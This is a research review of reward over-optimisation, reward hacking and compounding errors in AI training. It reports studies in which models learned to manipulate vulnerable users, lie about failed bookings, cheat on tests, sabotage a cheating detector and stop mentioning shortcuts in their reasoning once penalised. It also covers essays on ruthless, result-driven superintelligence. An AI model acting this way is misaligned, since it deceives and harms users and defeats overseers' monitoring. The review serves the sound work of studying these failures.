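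The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n does best at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4 all the improvement has gone. After fitting the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, Gao and colleagues used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and it held.

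They attribute the curve's rise and later decline to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and noise, so half of the apparent improvement is real, and more optimisation still helps. The decline probably occurs because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

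Larger proxies and more data made the decline milder, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, though the researchers compared only two sizes. A KL penalty gave no better result than stopping training early, at least with their settings.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this pattern as recurring in RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. It also appears in newer methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well, and that correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and might make it worse. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback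 slows the decline, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains diminish with each round.

### How far more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

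√min(log M, K)

The argument treats answers as random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. Finding the best draw also requires information from the comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, the policy is choosing among more answers than the data is sufficient to distinguish, so further optimisation mostly selects for the reward model's errors.

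They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the judge's labels had no noise, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation in peak performance. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well. Both formulas imply that the returns from more data shrink slowly. If the improvement were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. Ten times as much data would justify raising the KL limit by only about 2.3.

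This lets developers use the amount of feedback they have to decide how hard to optimise, which Gao's curves did not. But Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human raters. Their limit therefore guards against mistakes in learning what raters prefer, but not against systematic errors in the ratings. If raters prefer flattery, the limit will allow more optimisation towards flattery as the amount of feedback grows.

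### When a nearly right objective is still catastrophic

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked what could happen under unlimited optimisation. In their model, researchers check that an AI's values are close to human values and then let it optimise the world. They call the AI's values catastrophic if increasing its power eventually drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. They examined three ways in which an AI's values could be close to human values.

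The first is agreement on nearly every possible state of the world. Values run from 0 to 1, and if people consider no state perfect, a single error can be enough to make an AI's values catastrophic. For example, an AI might control two railway switches, which can be set in four ways. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one such mistake would still be enough. If people consider some states perfect and use more than two levels of value, the AI's values are catastrophic only if they are wrong about every perfect state and at least one other.

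The second framework has a continuous range of states and allows the AI's values to differ slightly from human values in most states and greatly in a small region. However strict the limits on the slight difference and on the size of the region, some set of values that meets them is catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove this by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst state that is too narrow for the check to rule out.

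In the third case, the AI's objective includes everything people care about but weights those things differently. A restaurant's AI might optimise for both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but give meals so much weight that it buys the cheapest ingredients and satisfaction falls to nothing. This can happen whenever an outcome that people would hate is also efficient, meaning that nothing they care about can improve without something else they care about getting worse. The AI will choose an efficient outcome, but it may choose the one people like least.

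These results show that catastrophic values can pass the checks, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect most natural values that pass a strict check to be good for people. It would be strange for training to produce a spike at exactly the worst state by accident. But reward models sometimes give high scores to nonsense, which is something like a spike. Aouad and colleagues also cite a related model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) in which an AI that optimises over a large number of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the assumptions made about errors, and nobody has measured it for a real system.

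### Limiting the pressure

All these dangers grow with optimisation, so developers could reduce them by optimising less. Behaviour that the starting model almost never produces stays rare under light optimisation. In the railway example, an AI that starts by choosing each of the four settings equally often causes a crash 70% of the time at β = 10. If it instead starts with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash and chooses the other settings equally often, that chance rises to only about 7 in a million at the same β.

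Developers can limit optimisation with a KL limit, which restricts how far the policy moves on average but still allows a large change in one rare behaviour. With a limit of 4, the probability of a disaster could rise from one in a million to one in three if the reward model scored it far too highly. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as the quantiliser, proposed by Taylor in 2016, which chooses at random from the best-scoring share of the actions its starting policy might take. If it chooses from the top 1.8%, the KL divergence is also 4, but no action becomes more than about 55 times as likely as before, so the disaster's probability is at most about 55 in a million however wrong the reward model's score is.

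Neither limit does much to prevent flattery. In the muscle example, agreement rose from 30% to 76% with a KL divergence of only 0.45, far below the 4 at which the best-of-n curve peaked. A quantiliser that chose from the top 1.8% of answers might agree every time, because the model already agrees in 30% of its answers.

A quantiliser also protects less well over long tasks. Even a mild one that chooses from the better half of its options at each step can make a particular sequence of 20 steps about a million times as likely as it was under the AI's original behaviour. Developers could apply the limit to the whole task, but the AI would then have to stay very close to that behaviour at each step.

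Limiting optimisation pressure also limits good behaviour. If a model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, the same quantiliser will find one at most 55 times in a million. To make a model reliably do what it now almost never does, developers have to let training change its behaviour much more, and must then depend on the reward being accurate for behaviour they have rarely seen.

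## Whether feedback training favours results over means

Training on a reward that measures results accurately can still produce bad conduct, because the reward usually doesn't reflect how the AI reached the result or what happens after the rating. "Greedy consequentialism" refers to both faults, but either can occur without the other.

A user might ask an AI agent to get a refund for a cancelled train. If the agent invents a medical emergency to persuade the rail company, the user gets the money and gives a high rating, even though the agent lied. If the agent deals honestly but accepts a voucher, it has used acceptable means, but the user may never manage to spend the voucher. Developers could ask for the rating a year later, which would reveal the wasted voucher but probably not the lie. They could find the lie by reading every message, but would not learn from the messages that the voucher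 went unused. Developers therefore need different remedies for agents that disregard how they get results and agents that neglect later consequences, and a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

### How a good result rewards bad steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps and receive a single reward at the end. The simplest policy-gradient method, on which most reinforcement learning for language models builds, adjusts the probability of every step in a run in proportion to

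R − b

Here R is the reward for the run and b is the average reward for runs of that kind. When R is greater than b, training makes every step in the run more likely, including steps that didn't help. In a chat, the steps are the words of the reply, so a false sentence in a well-rated answer becomes more likely along with the true sentences around it.

Over many runs, much of this accidental credit cancels out. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and in a tenth of its runs it deletes a test that its code fails. Those runs succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, so the average reward is 0.63. Runs in which the agent deletes a test average 0.27 above that and the others 0.03 below it, so training makes deletion more common. If the agent also opens a colleague's private files for no reason, and this has no effect on the tests, the gains from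 successful runs and the losses from failed ones balance, so training neither encourages nor removes this behaviour.

Some algorithms estimate how much each step contributed instead of giving every step the same credit. This reduces the accidental reward for useless steps, but it would not discourage deleting the test, because that step does raise the expected score.

By the same arithmetic, training discourages good conduct that makes success less likely. If an agent succeeds 55% of the time when it asks permission before changing a shared database, and 65% of the time when it doesn't, training will make it ask less often, even though nobody ever marked it down for asking. This may matter more than the occasional misdeed, since caution usually takes some time or lowers the chance of success.

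### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of both faults in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Companies have good commercial reasons to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and track user satisfaction. The researchers asked what a model would learn if some users rewarded harmful replies.

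The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had it talk to users simulated by language models, which were told how to react. After each round, they trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs up or down for each conversation, not comparisons between conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

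| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | To encourage the user |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
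| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At the start, the model behaved well except in some of its advice. Training could reward only replies the model happened to produce, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

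In the booking setting, the means was a lie, and the user would discover the harm it caused only after giving the rating. In the therapy setting, no action was hidden, and the user read exactly what the model said and liked it. Only a judgement that took the later harm into account would have gone against the reply.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user in a therapy-like conversation would reward bad advice, so they made only a small share of users vulnerable in this way. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the descriptions Claude wrote, the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others were independent. The effect persisted when the descriptions left out gullibility.

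A model can gain by targeting even a small minority of users if it can identify them accurately. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging a bad habit gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anybody else. A model that can't tell users apart would lose 0.96 points on average by encouraging everyone. If it classifies both kinds of user correctly 99% of the time, about two-thirds of those it labels vulnerable are, so encouraging only that group gains points on average. At 90% accuracy, only about 16% of them are, and encouraging them loses points. Targeting so small a group therefore requires clear cues. The experiment included such cues, and an assistant that remembers months of conversation might have them too.

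Tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. The researchers also took a model trained with 10% vulnerable users and had it write out private reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, although its training had never included such reasoning. The reasoning may not reflect how the model produced the reply, but it suggests that someone reading it would seldom find an openly stated bad motive.

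### Two repairs that partly backfired

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. But it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the repair had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a written constitution or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried punishing the vetoed replies instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped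 the model from lying about success. It learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about travelling in such weather, which was harder for the judge to recognise as a fault.

How far this applies to real products depends on how real people would rate such replies. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harm, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who do the harmful thing always have a good experience. Running the experiment on real people at risk would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The researchers cite Wen and colleagues' study with human judges as support, but Chandna and colleagues later found flaws in that study that make the support much weaker.

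The experiment is good evidence that if a recognisable minority of users reward harm, a model can learn to identify them through ordinary training. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they adopted false beliefs. This makes it plausible that such a minority exists, but does not show how large it is. Paid raters are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

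### Longer and shorter horizons

If the problem in the therapy setting is that nobody counts the later harm, the obvious remedy is a longer horizon, but researchers have disagreed about how long it should be. Some recommend that AI systems look only one step ahead, so that they have no incentive to change people, while others have lengthened the horizon to remove a bad incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these recommendations by separating three effects of the horizon's length.

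A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If an AI needs ten conversations to win someone's trust and then exploit it, training that covers only three conversations will never reward the full scheme. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile despite an initial loss of reward. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories, for example, becomes worthwhile only from the third step. Finally, a longer horizon can include drawbacks of influence that appear too late to count over a short one.

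Clickbait shows this last effect. Suppose an ordinary video earns a site 5 points per visit, while a misleading headline earns 8 on the first visit but only 2 on each later one, because the visitor stops trusting the site. Clickbait earns more over one visit, 8 points to 5. The totals are equal over two visits, and over five clickbait earns 16 points to the ordinary video's 25. A system will therefore choose clickbait if it looks only one visit ahead, but not if it looks five ahead. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

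Optimising over a short horizon can cause harm even when the system does not plan and gains nothing from changing the user. Developers run this risk when they train chat assistants on one reply at a time.

Training over months of conversation would count a later harm only if it lowered the user's ratings. Such training could also reward the model for changing what the user wants, as ratings given in hindsight can. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

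Williams and colleagues found serious harm in experiments lasting only one or two turns. They saw no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training. Better algorithms could make the same training work, so this result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

### Approval in advance

A longer horizon does not fix an AI's indifference to means, and it gives the AI more steps in which to prepare a trick. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed keeping the AI's own horizon short and having an overseer look ahead instead. They call the method MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

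In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step t includes all the rewards that follow:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r at the last step

Under MONA, it is

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval of the step. The overseer gives it by judging how useful the step is likely to be, without waiting to see the result. If an early step makes a later score easier to obtain by trickery, the later score adds nothing to the credit for the early step.

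In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. If easy tests lead to a pass 95% of the time and thorough ones 60%, ordinary training teaches the model to write easy tests. With MONA, an overseer approves of thorough tests and marks down easy ones, so writing thorough tests is the better choice whatever happens later. They found that ordinary training did lead the model to write easy tests and that MONA prevented this.

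The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a model assessing loan applications learned under ordinary training to pass on hidden information that its written summary was supposed to leave out. In the other, a simple grid world, an agent meant to push one block into a hole learned to obstruct a camera first so that it could push in more. MONA avoided both schemes without the researchers having to detect them.

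The main drawback of MONA is that the AI can plan only as well as its overseer can judge. A chess player trained this way would not learn a sacrifice that wins twenty moves later unless the overseer could see the point of it, whereas ordinary training would reinforce the sacrifice because it wins. MONA also requires the overseer to judge every step, and it does not prevent tricks that take only one step. For example, an overseer who enjoys flattery will reward a flattering reply.

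The tests were small, and the researchers built each setting around a trick they already knew about. Still, MONA addresses the problem of means more directly than better ratings of finished work do. It relies on the overseer's foresight about later consequences instead of real experience of them. This would help the man at the bar if the overseer knew a lot about addiction, but much less if the overseer shared his hope that one beer wouldn't matter.

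### Shortcuts in recent models

Indifference to means has become a more pressing problem now that developers train heavily on automatic checks. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* that each kind of training signal produces its own kind of fault. He links human approval to flattery, and automatic checks to behaving like a genie who grants wishes literally. When another language model is the judge, he expects trickery, mostly on tasks hard enough to confuse the judge. He relies on other people's reports and does not use these models heavily himself, so his account is better read as a hypothesis than as a survey. It does fit the basic mechanism, since a program that checks whether tests pass usually doesn't check why they pass.

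A model that learns to cheat on its tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed it to cheat in those ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time.

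Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating or making the safety training more varied helped. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped most of the wider misconduct even though the cheating continued. This suggests that the wider misconduct came largely from what the model learned about its own conduct, not from the shortcuts alone. The researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the study shows what reward hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how often this happens.

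Punishing bad means can also lead a model to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because the penalty applied to discussing shortcuts, the model could avoid it by leaving them out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The result also counts against a simple version of step-by-step rating, in which raters mark down every bad intention they can read.

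Models may also use means that they themselves judge to be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the model often judged the act harmful when asked about it separately, yet still did it during the task. Newer Claude models did it less often, though they more often said that they were being tested. Byrnes lists the incident among the results of training on automatic checks, but gives no evidence linking it to that stage of training. Whatever the cause, this behaviour weakens the optimists' hope that a model's knowledge of right and wrong will fill in what the reward leaves out.

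### Whether capable systems must put results first

Most models still behave well most of the time, but some researchers think this will change as systems become more capable. Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, starts by asking how any system does something impressive, such as founding a successful company, when random actions would almost never achieve it. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates people who know what to do, or it searches for whatever actions bring about a desired future. Of the two, only imitation carries over much of people's ordinary decency.

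In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that today's language models still owe most of their ability to imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this by guessing the chance that a model will get a difficult proof right. The chance rises from one in 10⁵⁰ for an untrained network to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training with automatic checks. By these guesses, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49 tenfold improvements.

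That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the later training still makes the proof 300 times more likely. If an unscrupulous shortcut also began at 0.1%, the same increase would make it common. Byrnes similarly thinks that automatic checks select for success by any means, and that people should take less comfort from imitation as this training grows.

A commenter on the superintelligence essay objects that a system built from imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more focused on results. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of models spend thousands of years in a sealed box, inventing new science. The models need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of results could do this reliably. He also thinks the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. The argument concerns a very long process, so it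 gives little reason to expect the same of a model that works for a few days before people check it.

Byrnes (2026), in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, makes his strongest claims about systems that choose all their actions by reinforcement learning or by searching through plans. He says these claims mostly do not apply to today's language models. For the systems he has in mind, he suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" before any proposed reward. A system that ruthlessly maximised presses of a supervisor's approval button, for example, might threaten the supervisor's family. Byrnes believes some reward could produce kindness, because he thinks human brains also learn by reinforcement and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. He says nobody yet knows how to write such a reward.

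Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett reach a related conclusion from the tasks that people will want AI to do. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), they define a consequentialist goal as one whose success depends only on the later state of the world. If G means that the AI achieved its goal, S is the later state and A is the actions that led to it, then

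P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

For some goals, anyone who knows how things turned out can judge whether the AI succeeded without knowing what it did. "The money is back in my account" is such a goal, but "Get my money back without lying" is not, because success depends partly on what the AI said.

They argue that nobody can specify a task like curing cancer by listing the right actions, because nobody knows what they are. The AI will meet obstacles that its developers did not foresee, so it can't rely on memorised answers. It has to recognise what leads to success and work out new strategies as it goes. A system that does this reliably will behave roughly as if it were pursuing outcomes, even if its inner workings are messy.

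Such a system could also have constraints, and Gillen and Barnett say that powerful agents need not act "by any means necessary". But they worry that these constraints may be shallow. An AI that never makes a false statement can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make. A rule against manipulating people would cover this, but they think such deeper rules usually refer to outcomes, such as whether the listener ends up with less accurate beliefs. Developers would then have to specify those outcomes correctly too.

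In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that safety doesn't require an AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. He wants systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The motives that matter most for this apply to the AI's own actions. An honest agent of this kind checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, and if so doesn't say it, even if telling that lie would prevent it from telling five later. Its aim is not to minimise the number of lies in the world. It can still work hard towards a distant result, but it does so to follow an instruction.

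Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate errors that would be disastrous in an AI with unlimited power. An image classifier can recognise cats very differently from how humans do, and fail on pictures designed to fool it, but still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI might have a concept slightly different from honesty and still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it actually meets. He notes that current models already behave well in many situations unlike their training.

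The comparison with cats is weakest where an agent is trying hard to succeed. Few people search for pictures that will fool a classifier, but an agent that searches through thousands of plans may find one that its scruples don't rule out. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. A small version of it appeared in the booking experiment when vetoes meant that lying no longer earned a reward. The model, which had no long-term ambition, found another way to avoid admitting failure.

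Carlsmith also accepts that the weight of a constraint is hard to set. If an AI gives lying a penalty of 50 points, it will lie for a gain of 100. If the penalty is infinite, it may refuse to say anything that has even a tiny chance of being false. He expects that constraints will need a finite weight, which means an AI would break them if the stakes were high enough. He therefore also wants developers to limit an AI's opportunities for serious misconduct.

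The two sides disagree less than the word "consequentialist" suggests. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to care about some results, but thinks it could also have other kinds of lasting preferences, as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend. Gillen and Barnett allow for constraints, and Carlsmith accepts that some useful systems will have to pursue distant outcomes. They disagree about whether training can produce constraints that hold when breaking them would bring success. The work on teaching Claude the reasons for good conduct gives Carlsmith some support, because the benefits extended to situations unlike those in training. The studies of cheating and hidden shortcuts show that rewards can also weaken good conduct or make bad conduct harder to detect.

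Carlsmith is optimistic only about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make later systems safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs turning down power when they have strange motives, and thinks anyone who has to do so should aim to stop as soon as possible.

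## Whether errors shrink or grow from one round to the next

Carlsmith's hope that models of intermediate ability will help make later ones safe depends on whether each model helps people find and remove the remaining faults or passes them on and adds more. People use "compounding errors" for both this build-up of faults across models and the failure of long tasks, but an agent can fail at a long task even while its training improves every month. The evidence is therefore easier to weigh one time scale at a time: the steps of a task, the rounds of training, and the generations of models that help train their successors.

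### Steps within a task

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unrecovered error at each step, it completes 100 steps without one about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to find how long a task can be before success falls to a given rate s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

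For a 50% chance of success, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Even a small error rate makes a long enough task likely to fail, but a small improvement in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, catching and repairing nine in ten of those errors raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as a baseline for this reason. In its own model, an agent's chance of finishing a long run depends mainly on how often it detects and repairs its errors.

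### Learning from an expert's good days

Some of the oldest theory on this subject concerns systems that learn by copying an expert. Recordings of a good driver show only the middle of the road, so a program that learns to drive from them is more likely to make another mistake once it drifts towards the edge.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes Ross and Bagnell's earlier result that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as about T²ε. For example, suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and is then wrong at every later step. It makes about 4.9 errors on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many. If its mistakes didn't affect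 later steps, it would average 0.1 errors over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner drive and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into. It adds the answers to the training data and repeats the process. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T, the length of the task. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

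Collecting ratings of a model's current outputs, instead of its older ones, applies the same idea to feedback training. This should help an agent learn to recover from a failed software test, but it helps much less with an action nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Later theory makes the original result look less general. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain copying with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a learner for giving low probability to what the expert did. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner can represent the expert exactly with one rule for all steps, the total error grows only linearly with task length, even without feedback on the situations the learner itself reaches.

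This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead took the number of demonstrations as given, and showed that a larger number lowers the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the task, however long the task is. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying was no less successful on longer tasks. But they proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert's choices are partly random. None of this theory helps if the expert is consistently wrong, because the learner's goal is to match the expert.

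### How recent agents go wrong

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that required no planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. It was then shown one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. Nearly all of the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best model in one set fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

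To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Models did somewhat worse late in the task even when the record contained no errors, and worse still when the researchers added some. Seeing errors that appeared to be their own made the models more likely to err. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

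Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs by agents working on real tasks in software, computer use and science. People had labelled every step of the software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect.

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
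| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors cluster strongly in these figures, but that doesn't mean they keep multiplying. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, the share of wrong steps would level off at about 5% in software engineering and 11% in computer use. Hard tasks also produce several wrong steps in a row without one causing the next, so the table probably overstates the harm each error does. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that errors cause more errors, because they chose which errors the models saw.

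A run can also fail while most of its steps look fine. After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs the last step looked correct. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests alerted them. Computer-use agents usually noticed a problem but solved the task only 19% of the time.

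That difference matters for feedback training, because a rater has to find the first mistake to correct it. The best of six leading models found it in fewer than a third of the runs. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to find it. Using Scout to choose among several attempts raised success on one benchmark of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. Errors within a task can therefore be partly corrected, if there are good labels to train the corrector on.

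### Whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task, which gives their success rate a half-life. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that, for every model tested, success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. Ord took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

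Another explanation is that runs on harder tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly runs on easier ones. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 5% chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 2.55%. After 100 steps, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is only 0.13%, even though the rate for each task has not changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that it is impossible to distinguish these explanations using the curves Ord relied on, which are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

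Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task every time, and the largest single cause was longer lists in the prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured accuracy within long runs and found that it fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The direct evidence suggests that error rates rise within a task, at least for the models and tasks studied, but it doesn't support a single law for how accuracy declines. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed, and that researchers cannot yet predict which.

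### A simple model of repeated training

Training has its own kind of repetition. Developers collect feedback, train the model, and collect more feedback on what it now does. The following model is only an illustration, but it shows what people disagree about:

next error = ρ × current error + new error

The error could be the percentage of replies that flatter users by contradicting the facts. ρ is the factor by which existing error is multiplied from one round to the next. If the error starts at zero and each round adds 1 percentage point of new error, it develops as follows.

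| Rounds | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |

When ρ is below 1, the error settles at the amount added each round divided by (1 − ρ). If each round adds 1 point and ρ is 0.8, that is 5 points. When ρ is above 1, the error keeps growing until something outside the model stops it, such as the fact that a percentage can't exceed 100. After five rounds the errors are still similar in size, so a developer with a noisy test could easily mistake one case for another.

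Even when ρ is below 1, the error can settle at a dangerous level. At 0.95, it would eventually reach 20 points. The optimists' argument therefore requires ρ to be well below 1 and the new error to be small, while the pessimists' argument doesn't depend on runaway growth.

### Repeating RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model replaced the human raters and supplied the true score. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrained the smaller reward model and trained the policy again.

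Errors shrank with the best set-up, in which the researchers kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each round. The reward model's score and the true score moved closer together, although most methods improved little after the third round and a gap remained after the fourth.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. In one version, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score was zero or lower in rounds three and four. Starting each round partway between the old policy and the new one helped on average, but did not fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong. So the same feedback can give a ρ below or above 1, depending on what developers carry forward to the next round.

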